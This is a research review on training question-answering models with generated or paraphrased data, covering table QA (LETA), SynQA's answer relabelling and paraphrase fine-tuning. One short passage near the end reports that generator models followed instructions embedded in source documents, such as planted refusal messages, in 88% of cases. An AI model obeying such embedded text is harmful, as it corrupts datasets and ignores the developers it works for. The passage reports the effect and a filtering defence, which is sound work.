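| Sentence-level rewording | 94.0% | 92.0% | $80 | $1.50 |

GPT-3's rewordings were nearly as good as the annotators' by this measure, but the evaluators preferred the human versions in direct comparison. At these prices, three rewordings of each of the 11,321 questions in the WTQ training set would cost about $510 from GPT-3 and about $27,000 from human annotators.

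The edits to table content were clearly worse, but low ratings did not always mean small gains. Split columns had the lowest ratings, yet LETA improved TAPAS by 3.8 points on them, perhaps because a clumsy column name can lower the rating without making the recorded answer wrong. LETA brought almost no gain on removed columns, but removing a column had lowered TAPAS's score by only 2.7 points, so there was little to recover.

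The four kinds of error in the question rewordings have different effects on training:

- *Changed meaning.* When "the 1900's" becomes "the nineteenth century", the copied answer is usually wrong.
- *Missing information.* If the new question drops the stock codes but the recorded answer still contains them, the example teaches the model to give more than the question asks for.
- *Hallucination*, or invented detail. When the new question names "Hey Ya!", the recorded singer may even be right, but the model can't confirm that from the table.
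- *Mismatch with the prompt.* Changing "players" to "athletes" instead of rewording "How many" adds no label noise, because the answer is still correct.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how common each error was, so the 8 to 10% of question rewordings rated below 4 give only a rough idea of how many labels were wrong.

### Is "less noise" the reason?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that LETA lowers clean accuracy less than RTA does because it "introduces less noise", since large language models write more natural examples. They also mention the general trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which can arise even from correct examples when data are scarce.

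The LETA models were more robust than the RTA models on most test sets and also lost less clean accuracy. If a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy were the only cause, we would expect the more robust models to lose more, so the quality of the examples is a natural explanation for the difference. The trade-off could still account for some or all of the 1.8 and 2.0 points that LETA lost.

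However, the evaluators rated only LETA's and the annotators' examples, so the experiment didn't measure RTA's noise. The researchers also don't report how many examples each method added, and a larger generated share could increase the loss even if the error rate were the same. "Noise" also covers both wrong answers and unnatural wording. A direct test would keep the number of examples fixed and vary only the share of faulty ones. Chance may also have contributed to the 1.2-point gap between the two TAPAS models, which amounts to about 34 of the 2,831 unaltered questions. There are no repeated runs to show how much such scores vary.

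Clean accuracy might also fall because shortcuts work on the original data. WTQ questions often concern the first three or last two rows of a table, so a model can score higher by favouring those rows. Training on shuffled tables discourages this, which could lower accuracy on unshuffled ones even if every added example were flawless.

For row order, one result in the same study counts against this explanation. TableFormer, a redesign of TAPAS that handles rows and columns differently, lost only 0.1 points when the rows were shuffled, and its clean accuracy was 51.3%, three points above that of TAPAS. A model can apparently be insensitive to row order without losing clean accuracy. Shortcuts in question wording, such as relying on "how many", could still have contributed to the loss.

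### Later training experiments

Much larger models remained sensitive to table layout. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled the rows and columns of WTQ tables after removing questions about position. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.78 and Gemini 2.5's from 0.88 to 0.68. They proposed training on the most damaging orders but did not try it.

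Rewording also affects models that turn questions into database queries. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 65.2% on paraphrased questions. Each model was tested on its own paraphrases, so some of the loss may come from paraphrases that changed a question's meaning.

*EvoSchema* (2026), an experiment on database queries, reports a pattern of results similar to LETA's. Training on altered database layouts helped when columns were split or whole tables changed, but it slightly lowered accuracy on the original databases and on those with added, removed or renamed columns. For example, when asked which group the superhero A-Bomb belongs to, the model trained on altered layouts looked up his team instead of his race. The researchers suggest "minor noise" from the added data as a cause, much as Zhao and colleagues did.

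Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) on a mixture of intact and damaged tables improved its accuracy on both. Their program damaged WTQ tables in ways a person could repair, such as replacing 5 with S or shifting a column down. It produced 3,891 variants, but a judge model rejected 69% of them for breaking the table's meaning, and 506 remained after further checks by the model and by people. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 32.6% to 55.9% on intact tables and from 30.4% to 39.1% on damaged ones.

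Dutta and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one that had received no fine-tuning, so the improvement on intact tables could come simply from practice at the task. Without a model trained only on intact tables, the comparison can't show whether the damaged tables reduced accuracy on intact ones. Their test set was also small, with 177 examples. The LETA experiment, by contrast, compared its augmented models with ones fine-tuned on the original questions alone.

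The variety of the generated data can matter as much as its source. In *TableDreamer*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write tables, instructions and answers, and then vary the tables' headers, formats and row order. They kept the examples that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters handled badly, and trained the model on 27,000 of them. Its average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 60.7%. Without the altered tables, the average was 55.4%, but that training set was also smaller, at 19,000 examples.

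The same Llama model averaged 19.2% and 16.4% after training on two older datasets, whose questions were built largely from templates or database queries. But training on two datasets written by GPT-3.5 also lowered its average, to 29.7% and 38.7%. Zheng and colleagues blame the narrow range of tables and tasks. Their benchmarks mix many tasks and table formats, so the averages don't separate clean accuracy from robust accuracy.

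Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Table*, do report the two separately. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked solutions that stronger models had written, keeping only those with acceptable final answers. They compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question repeatedly and receives a reward for matching the recorded answer.

| Training | WTQ, original tables | WTQ, shuffled rows and columns |
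|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Model-written solutions | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Solutions, then reinforcement learning | 75.5% | 68.2% |

Training on the written solutions improved both scores, but the loss from shuffling grew from 10.0 to 14.7 points. Reinforcement learning gave almost the same clean accuracy but reduced that loss to 6.0 points, a difference that the clean scores alone would not have shown. Lei and colleagues attribute it to the limits of imitation.

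Some remedies leave the language model's weights unchanged. *RoTA* (2026) describes a module added to a language model to help it use a table's structure. It reached 65.4% accuracy on original tables and 57.3% on tables with shuffled rows and columns, compared with 59.9% and 53.3% for an earlier module. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, a warning in the prompt that tables may be damaged raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on damaged tables from 65.0% to 74.1%.

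Shuffling tables can also help models handle errors in them. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to find faulty entries that affected an answer. GPT-5 Mini found all the affected rows in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top of the table, and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. They therefore had models inspect several shuffled copies of each table, combine the findings and follow instructions for handling the errors. Across five models, this raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points over a baseline that could run code, but required extra computation for every question.

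## Generated question-answer pairs for reading comprehension

Zhao and colleagues do not describe checking their generated examples before training on them. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, compared several ways of checking, and trained models on nearly the same generated questions with and without corrected answers. Their task was reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by copying a span (a run of consecutive words) from a passage. Their method, SynQA, is dated because it used models far smaller than current ones, but the comparison measures the harm from wrong answers unusually directly.

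The clean test was SQuAD, a collection of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The robustness test, AdversarialQA, uses the same passages but harder questions, written by people trying to find ones that a live model got wrong. It has three parts, written against the models BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The RoBERTa part is the hardest because RoBERTa was the strongest of the three. Robust accuracy here means the score on these harder questions, whereas in the table experiments it meant the score on reworded versions of existing questions.

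Most scores in this section are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. If the recorded answer is "Denver Broncos" and a model answers "champion Denver Broncos", the model's answer contains both recorded words (a recall of 1), and two of its three words are right (a precision of 2/3). F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, here 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

### From a passage to a question

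SynQA starts with the passages in the SQuAD training set. The next stage picks spans that could serve as answers. A list of names and dates would miss many of them, because the annotators' answers are often longer phrases and often overlap, as "February 7" and "February 7, 2016" do. Bartolo and colleagues trained a network to score every possible span by its first word i and last word j:

p(i, j) = σ(sᵢ · eⱼ / √d)

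Here sᵢ and eⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes for the two words, and σ converts the result into a probability. This network found 44.2% of the annotators' answers in test passages, while a program that picks out names, dates and quantities found 30.0%.

In the third stage, BART, an early text-generating model, writes a question for each passage and answer. The researchers trained several versions of BART on different human-written questions and read 30 questions from each. The most common fault was an answer mismatch, a well-formed question whose correct answer is not the one BART was given. In one case, BART was given a passage about actors in *Doctor Who* and the answer "Derek Jacobi", and wrote "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" According to the passage, both men played a character other than the Doctor, and Jacobi had the role before Simm.

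They also used each version to write 87,598 questions for human-chosen answers, and trained a RoBERTa reading model on those questions alone.

| Questions BART learned from | Answer mismatches | Other invalid questions | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on the hardest part of AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (10,000) | 10.0% | 0% | 82.6 | 22.3 |
| AdversarialQA, BiDAF part | 30.0% | 0% | 80.4 | 32.5 |
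| AdversarialQA, BERT part | 23.3% | 0% | 80.2 | 29.5 |
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa part | 20.0% | 10.0% | 77.9 | 32.0 |
| AdversarialQA, all parts | 16.7% | 6.7% | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD (10,000) and all of AdversarialQA | 6.7% | 0% | 84.7 | 28.8 |

The lowest mismatch rate, 6.7%, is two mismatches in 30 questions. If the true rate were 15%, a sample of 30 would still contain two or fewer mismatches about 15% of the time.

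Bartolo and colleagues chose the version of BART trained on both collections, which gave the best scores on SQuAD and on two parts of AdversarialQA. On the hardest part, it gave a score 4.5 points lower than the version trained on AdversarialQA alone, even though seven of the 30 questions that version wrote were faulty. Apparently, it mattered more there that the questions resembled the test questions than that fewer of them had errors.

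### Checking and relabelling the answers

A common safeguard is the *round-trip check*. A trained reading model answers the generated question, and the developer keeps the pair only if the model gives the same answer the generator started from. This removes most mismatches, since a model that reads the *Doctor Who* question is unlikely to answer "Derek Jacobi".

The check also removes valid questions that the checking model can't answer. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions, all with correct answers, and the checking model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. The check keeps 900 easy and 400 hard questions, so the hard share falls from 50% to 31%. This is a serious loss for a method meant to produce questions that models get wrong.

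Bartolo and colleagues used six reading models, trained from different random starting points, and compared two ways of using their answers. The strict version keeps a pair only if all six models give the original answer. The other follows an agreement rule:

1. If at least five of the six models give the original answer, keep the pair.
2. Otherwise, if at least two models agree with each other, replace the original answer with theirs.
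3. If no two models agree, discard the pair.

Suppose BART starts from "Derek Jacobi" but writes a question whose correct answer is "Michelle Gomez", another actor in the passage. If the models answer "Michelle Gomez", the strict check discards the question, while the agreement rule keeps it with the correct answer. The agreement rule can also keep a hard question that the strict check would discard because only three models get it right. However, two models are enough to change a label, and models that differ only in their random starting points may make the same mistake. The rule would then replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

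The next table gives the F1 scores of RoBERTa reading models trained on each set of pairs. "Thresholded" sets include only pairs whose answers received a high enough probability from the span-scoring network.

| Training data | Pairs | SQuAD | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written SQuAD | 87,599 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| Human-written SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 117,599 | 86.9 | 72.2 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
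| Generated, thresholded only | 393,164 | 82.0 | 60.3 | 46.8 | 32.4 |
| Generated, all six models agree | 250,188 | 86.2 | 67.7 | 54.6 | 40.3 |
| Generated, relabelled | 528,694 | 87.0 | 67.9 | 57.6 | 44.6 |
| Generated, thresholded and relabelled | 380,785 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |

Relabelling the thresholded pairs raised clean F1 from 82.0 to 87.0, about the same as the score from training on human-written data. On the hardest part, it raised F1 from 32.4 to 45.9, closing 62% of the gap to human-written data. The relabelled set has only about 3% fewer pairs than the thresholded one, so most of the improvement probably comes from changed answers rather than discarded questions.

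A gain of 5 points on SQuAD seems large for a generator with a mismatch rate of 6.7%, which is far below the level at which wrong labels would outnumber right ones in the earlier majority-learner example. The hand check may have missed less obvious errors in where answers start and end. In a passage about a Super Bowl, the span-scoring network picked "24" and "10" as separate answers, but the annotators had marked the whole score, "24–10". Reading models trained on human-written answers tend to reproduce the annotators' choices, so relabelling may have corrected the boundaries of many answers as well as outright mistakes. The researchers don't report how many answers changed, or how.

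Filters that didn't compare answers had much less effect. The researchers tried discarding pairs to which the span-scoring network or BART gave a low probability, and pairs they estimated would increase errors on held-out data. With these filters, SQuAD F1 was between 81.9 and 83.1, compared with 82.6 for an unfiltered set of 566,730 pairs. A low probability may mean that a question is unusual, but it doesn't show whether the recorded answer is right.

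The strict check kept 44% as many pairs as the unfiltered set, while relabelling kept 93%. Relabelling scored 0.8 points higher on SQuAD and 4.3 points higher on the hardest part. With every training set cut to 15,000 pairs, relabelling's lead was still 0.8 points on SQuAD but fell to 2.0 on the hardest part, and it scored 1.2 points lower than the strict check on the BiDAF part. Some of its advantage came from keeping more questions.

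Even the models trained entirely on generated pairs depended on human work, because BART had learned from about 40,000 human-written questions.

### A trial with human adversaries

For the final models, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa in two stages, first on the 380,785 relabelled pairs and then on the human-written questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA. This worked slightly better than mixing all the data together, likely because training on human-written answers last can correct errors learned in the first stage. They also trained another model with 1.5 million generated questions about other Wikipedia passages added to the first stage.

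The researchers then had crowdworkers try to fool the models. They assigned each worker at random to one of four models and didn't say which. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 for each one that the model got wrong and an expert confirmed as valid. No worker could ask more than 50 questions. The main measure averages the workers' individual success rates, so that someone who asks 50 questions counts no more than someone who asks five:

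error rate = (1/n) Σ (confirmed model errorsᵢ / questionsᵢ)

where n is the number of workers and i stands for one of them.

| Training data | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on the hardest part | Error rate against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 90.4 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 90.2 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| Generated pairs first, then both | 94.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Generated pairs and 1.5 million more first, then both | 94.3 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

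Generated pairs halved the error rate, from 17.6% to 8.8%. Workers spent an average of 113 seconds per question on the model trained with generated data and 96 seconds on the one trained without it, so less effort doesn't explain the drop. The trial is also better evidence than AdversarialQA alone, because BART had learned from AdversarialQA's training questions, while the workers could ask anything.

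Adding 1.5 million more pairs raised the error rate to 12.3%. Chance may explain part of this, because only about 30 people tested each of these two models. But F1 on TriviaQA, a separate question collection, also fell, from 70.8 without generated data to 70.2 with the smaller set and 65.5 with the larger one. The models trained on the two generated sets scored almost the same on AdversarialQA, so the difference did not show up on that benchmark.

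Clean accuracy did not fall in these experiments. The SQuAD scores in this table come from a different version of the test data than those in the previous table, but within this table the generated pairs added 4.1 points. With ELECTRA, a stronger reading model, clean F1 barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.6, and F1 on the hardest part rose from 58.0 to 61.0.

The models also became less sensitive to small edits. Swapping two neighbouring letters in a question changed the answer in 12.8% of cases without generated data and in 7.0% with the smaller generated set. The share of answers that changed when an irrelevant sentence was added to the passage fell from 14.5% to 6.3%. However, the models got worse at the simple skill of matching "he" or "she" to a name. Failures on tests of this skill rose from 0.4% to 4.7%, and to 15.5% with the extra 1.5 million pairs.

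The filtering experiment shows how much relabelling helps when a model sees only generated data. Bartolo and colleagues did not run the second stage on a model trained on unrelabelled pairs, so relabelling's contribution to the 8.8% is unknown.

### Writing new passages

SynQA generates new questions about existing text. Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha (2023), in *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering*, generated the passages too. They gave GPT-3.5 a question from SQuAD and asked for a passage that answered it. A smaller model then wrote question-answer pairs about the passage, and a round-trip check filtered them. False statements in a passage need not cause label noise, because the recorded answer only has to be correct according to the passage.

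A small RoBERTa model was trained on real data, on generated data, and on equal amounts of both, then tested on SQuAD and on four other datasets with the same question format but different text. The gap in this table of F1 scores is the SQuAD score minus the average of the other four.

| Training data | SQuAD | Newer Wikipedia questions | *New York Times* | Amazon reviews | Reddit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
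| Real | 90.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 6.5 |
| Generated | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 4.1 |
| Equal mixture | 92.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 7.2 |

The model trained only on generated data was the least accurate on every test. It lost 10.9 points on SQuAD and an average of 8.5 on the other collections, so the gap between them narrowed only because the SQuAD score fell further. Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha describe this as better robustness with lower absolute performance. The model trained on the mixture had the widest gap but was the most accurate on every test, so it would be the better choice for any of these kinds of text.

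The mixture also had twice as much training data, which could explain some of its lead. As a control, the researchers generated questions about real Wikipedia paragraphs. Adding these to the real data raised F1 to 93.4 on SQuAD but lowered it to 79.4 on the *New York Times* articles, which suggests that varied passages help with unfamiliar text and more questions about Wikipedia do not. The exact-match scores are less clear, with the control model scoring 2.0 points higher than the real-data model on the *New York Times* articles and 3.9 points lower on Reddit.

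They recommend equal amounts of real and generated data, well above the 20% limit on generated data that Du, Wu and colleagues suggested. Their results don't show that this ratio is better than others, since doubling the generated data changed the average on the four shifted collections by only 0.1 points. They also kept the number of real examples the same in these mixtures, whereas Du, Wu and colleagues replaced real examples with generated ones.

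Training on edited versions of existing passages has had less favourable results. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with earlier or later versions from Wikipedia's edit history and added 22,033 questions about such passages to the training set. On 234 test questions chosen because models had failed on the edited text, F1 on the edited passages rose for four of six models, but F1 on the originals fell for five. For DeBERTa, the strongest of the six on the original passages, F1 rose from 78.5 to 81.5 on the edited passages and fell from 92.5 to 91.8 on the originals. People wrote these edits, so accuracy on unaltered passages can fall even when the added training text is not model-generated. Larger models also did worse on the edited passages than on the originals. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions was 93.2% with the original passages and 85.9%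 with the edited ones.

### Many wrong answers, little visible harm

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020) put variety ahead of correctness in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*. Their generator draws one set of random numbers before choosing an answer and another before writing the question, so it can produce many different pairs from one paragraph. They filtered the pairs with simple rules, such as length limits, and did not use a reading model to check the answers. Human evaluators judged about 30% of the answers wrong, compared with 2.8% for SemQG, another generator, and 7.5% for SQuAD itself.

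They trained BERT on the generated pairs and then on human-written SQuAD questions. F1 rose from 83.5 to 84.5 on SQuAD. It also rose on 11 of 12 challenge sets, which included paraphrases, typing errors and news articles, and stayed the same on the other. SemQG's pairs raised the SQuAD score to 84.7 but lowered the scores on two challenge sets by 0.6 and 0.2 points.

This is weak evidence that variety matters more than accuracy. The largest improvement, 8.8 points, was on a set of only 56 adversarial paraphrases. The average gain on the other 11 sets was 1.4 points, slightly less than the 1.6 points from SemQG. The result does show that a model can tolerate many wrong generated answers if it is then trained on human-written data. This is consistent with SynQA's second stage correcting errors from the first, although neither study tested that directly.

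Having some human-written data may matter more than how large its share is. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the training set the same size and replaced human-written examples with ones from GPT-3.5, for question answering and for checking claims against evidence. Replacing up to 90% usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human-written ones reliably improved on purely generated data. They found the same pattern when they used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generators.

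In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated seven increasingly varied training sets for answering questions about long stories. Greater variety generally reduced prediction error on real questions, but models trained on any of the seven sets still did worse than models trained on real data.

### What later generators have changed

Larger language models write sounder questions, but not uniformly. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) measured what share of generated questions and requests the source document supported. Across three document collections, the share was 71% to 95% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 87% to 96% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model also checked for support, so it was partly judging its own work. In *pdfQA* (2026), a set of test questions about PDF documents, quality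 filters rejected 20.4% of the generated pairs.

Better models also tend to ask about the same parts of a document. Alimaskina and colleagues found that new questions soon returned to passages that already had several questions. When they added a line above an unremarkable paragraph to label it the most important one, the share of questions about it rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. They recommend assigning a particular sentence to each question.

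The model writing the answers may also follow instructions in the source text. For example, if a web page contains a standard refusal message, the model may refuse to answer, and the refusal becomes the recorded answer. Models complied with such passages in 88% of cases on average, and removing suspicious passages beforehand reduced this to 13%.

Developers have also made the checks more elaborate. *SciLENS* (2026) draws four models at random from a pool of 20 and keeps a pair only if all four, after searching for evidence, judge the answer correct and unique. Models from a varied pool are less likely to share a mistake than six copies of RoBERTa, and judging an answer against evidence can be easier than finding the answer. But requiring unanimity is still strict. If each model wrongly rejected a valid question 20% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of valid questions would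 be kept.

Like SynQA's agreement rule, the check in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) looks for other answers that models often give. If a judge model rates a common alternative above the recorded answer, or marks both as correct, the developers discard the question instead of relabelling it. They also discard questions that a weak model answers better than a strong one, since this often means that the recorded answer is plausible but wrong. *S³-R1* (2026) uses a more lenient check, keeping a question if two model-written answers share enough words, because requiring an exact match would discard too many questions.

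Both systems generate questions for reinforcement learning, where the recorded answer determines whether the model receives a reward. Wrong answers reduce accuracy there too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports 8% to 10% lower accuracy than with clean data.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, made difficulty part of the generator's own training. One language model plays two roles. As Challenger it reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and as Reasoner it tries the question eight times without seeing the document. If p is the share of attempts that match the recorded answer, the Challenger's reward for a valid question is

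r = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The reward is 1 when four of the eight attempts succeed, about 0.82 when two do, 0.37 when one does, and 0.04 when none or all eight do. A round-trip check would keep the questions that the model always answers correctly and discard about half of those it answers correctly half the time, which are the ones *SPICE* rewards most.

Questions with plainly wrong recorded answers receive little reward, because few of the model's attempts match those answers. An ambiguous question can still receive the full reward if the model gives each of two defensible answers half the time. Training in both roles raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and general reasoning tests from 35.8% to 44.9%. Those tests use standard questions, so they don't show whether the model also became more robust to altered ones.

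## Training language models on paraphrased questions

Language models can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it is reworded. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 9,910 short factual questions from the SimpleQuestions collection, and it answered 5,437 correctly. When they reworded each of those once without changing its meaning, GPT-5 failed on 9.9%. When they reworded each five times, it failed on at least one version of 26.0% of the questions. That figure would have been about 41% if the failures had been independent, so the failures seem to cluster on certain questions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did far worse, failing on 40.1% with one rewording and 86.7% with five.

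These rewordings were harder than those most people would write. They came from a model that was rewarded during training for causing wrong answers, and its instructions suggested devices such as double negatives and archaic language. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used more natural paraphrases and filtered them strictly. Across 13 models, average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but in the worst case the answers to about 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94.0% to 89.7%.

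### A paraphraser that looks for failures

Some language models keep a question's meaning when they paraphrase it but barely change the wording, while others vary the wording more but lose the meaning. Yu and colleagues compared several models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. The researchers' variety score is higher when a question's paraphrases differ more from one another.

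| Paraphraser | Kept the meaning | Variety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 0.40 | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 | 84.9% |
| Trained paraphraser, after stage one | 80.4% | 0.86 | 69.5% |
| Trained paraphraser, after both stages | 87.5% | 0.93 | 81.4% |

Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording freely, but more than a third of its paraphrases changed the question's meaning, so reusing the original answers would produce a lot of label noise. Qwen3-4B almost always kept the meaning because it barely changed the text.

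Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage used the score for faithful and varied paraphrases introduced earlier. A faithful paraphrase scores 1 + d, where d is its diversity score, between 0 and 1, and an unfaithful one scores 0.

Stage two adds a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which answers the paraphrased question. The judge compares its answer with the recorded one and assigns h = 0 for a match, 1 for a partial match, such as an answer that is too general, and 2 for a wrong answer. The reward for a faithful paraphrase is

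r = 1 + d + h if h > 0, and r = 0 if h = 0.

A paraphrase scores zero if the model still answers correctly, however original the wording, and even a near-copy can score 3 if it causes a wrong answer. The paraphraser trains on about 7,000 questions that the answering model got right before rewording, so that Yu and colleagues can attribute a wrong answer to the paraphrase. Stage one has to come first because a paraphraser that often changes the meaning would receive too many zeros to learn from.

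If a paraphrase changes a question's meaning and the judge fails to detect it, the recorded answer no longer fits the question, and the paraphraser will probably receive the full stage-two reward. Human annotators rated 83% of paraphrases faithful in a sample covering 100 questions, while the judge rated 87.5% of the full set faithful. The sample is small, so the gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, unfaithful paraphrases could account for up to 4.5 points of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate on TruthfulQA. They would explain a much smaller share of the failures of smaller models, whose failure rates were often above 40%.

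Training a paraphraser may also be unnecessary for a developer who can afford a large model. Given the same instructions, DeepSeek-V3 wrote paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 50.8% of questions after one attempt, compared with 45.5% for the trained paraphraser. After five attempts, the two failure rates were almost equal.

### Gains in consistency and a fall in occasional successes

To see whether the paraphrases were useful for training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They paraphrased the SimpleQuestions training questions, discarded any that failed the meaning check, and paired the rest with the original answers. For the test, each of four paraphrasers wrote eight versions of every question, and the researchers again kept only the faithful ones.

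They scored the results in three ways. "Average" is accuracy over individual paraphrases. "All" is the share of questions for which the model answered every paraphrase correctly, and "any" is the share for which it answered at least one correctly. Each cell gives the percentage before and after fine-tuning.

| Test questions | Paraphraser used for the test | Average | All | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
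| SimpleQuestions | Trained paraphraser | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| SimpleQuestions | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2 → 26.7 | 6.3 → 18.7 | 41.2 → 35.9 |
| SimpleQuestions | Qwen3-8B | 24.5 → 27.4 | 10.8 → 19.1 | 40.8 → 35.9 |
| PopQA | Trained paraphraser | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |
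| PopQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 16.7 → 18.1 | 7.9 → 11.1 | 26.2 → 24.1 |
| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 17.1 → 18.7 | 9.2 → 12.9 | 24.5 → 23.0 |

The "all" score rose in every row, including those for PopQA, a separate collection of factual questions. It also rose for paraphrasers not used in training, so the model had not merely learned one paraphraser's style.

The "any" score fell in every row, by up to 6.1 points. Some of this drop may come from losing lucky guesses. A model that guesses independently and is right one time in eight will answer at least one of eight paraphrases correctly for 66% of questions. If it instead makes one guess per question and repeats it for all eight paraphrases, the figure is 12.5%, although its average accuracy is the same.

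The fall could also mean that the model can no longer recall some facts it used to recall under certain wordings. This would matter to developers who paraphrase questions when running the model. Faghih and colleagues improved accuracy by having models paraphrase a question before choosing an answer, which works only if at least one wording leads to the right answer.

Yu and colleagues did not report Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the original wording before and after fine-tuning, so the effect of fine-tuning on that accuracy is unknown. They also did not fine-tune a comparison model on the original questions alone. Training on SimpleQuestions may have taught the model what kind of answer the dataset expects, which could explain part of the larger gains there.

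### Restating the question before answering

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to restate a question in their own words before choosing an answer. The questions came from existing multiple-choice datasets on general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question but left the answer options unchanged, so each question had three versions, including the original.

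Llama-3.1-8B then answered every version eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi kept a question if Llama was right all eight times on only one or two of the three versions. This left 3,134 of 13,068 general-knowledge questions and 7,140 of 18,542 mathematics questions. Choi used 70% of them for training and 15% for the final test.

Selecting inconsistent questions also tends to select faulty paraphrases. If a paraphrase drops a condition, as some did in the table experiments, Llama may get the original right and the paraphrase wrong, which qualifies the question for selection. If 5% of the mathematics questions had such a paraphrase and all of them qualified, they would make up 13% of the selected set.

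Choi cites Llama's similar accuracy on all three versions as evidence that the paraphrases were good. In mathematics, its accuracy was 59.7% on the originals, 58.2% on Claude's versions and 53.8% on Gemini's. Gemini's versions may have been harder to understand, or more of them may have been wrong.

To measure consistency, Choi calculates a model's accuracy on each version of a question and takes the standard deviation of the three results. The score is based on the average of these deviations over all questions:

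consistency = −log₂(average standard deviation).

For example, a model that is right in 8, 6 and 4 of the eight orders has accuracies of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Each one-point increase in the score halves the standard deviation. Llama's score on general knowledge rose from 2.186 to 2.629 after training, so its average standard deviation fell from 2^−2.186, or 0.22, to 0.16.

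The next table shows all the scores converted in this way, so a lower deviation means more consistent answers. Accuracy covers the three versions together, so it is not clean accuracy.

| Model | General knowledge, accuracy | General knowledge, deviation | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 → 0.798 | 0.22 → 0.16 | 0.738 → 0.685 | 0.26 → 0.20 |
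| Mistral-7B | 0.697 → 0.735 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.344 → 0.405 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.802 → 0.821 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.942 → 0.951 | 0.045 → 0.035 |

All three models became more accurate and more consistent on general knowledge. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while Mistral gained 6.1 points but became slightly less consistent.

Mistral's result may come from how the score is calculated. A model that gets every version of a question wrong has a deviation of zero, so it counts as perfectly consistent. Before training, Mistral answered only about a third of the mathematics questions correctly, and its answers varied less than Llama's. As its accuracy rose towards 50%, it could more often be right on one version of a question and wrong on another.

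This doesn't explain Llama's result. Llama's accuracy also moved towards 50%, which should have increased the variation, but the variation fell.

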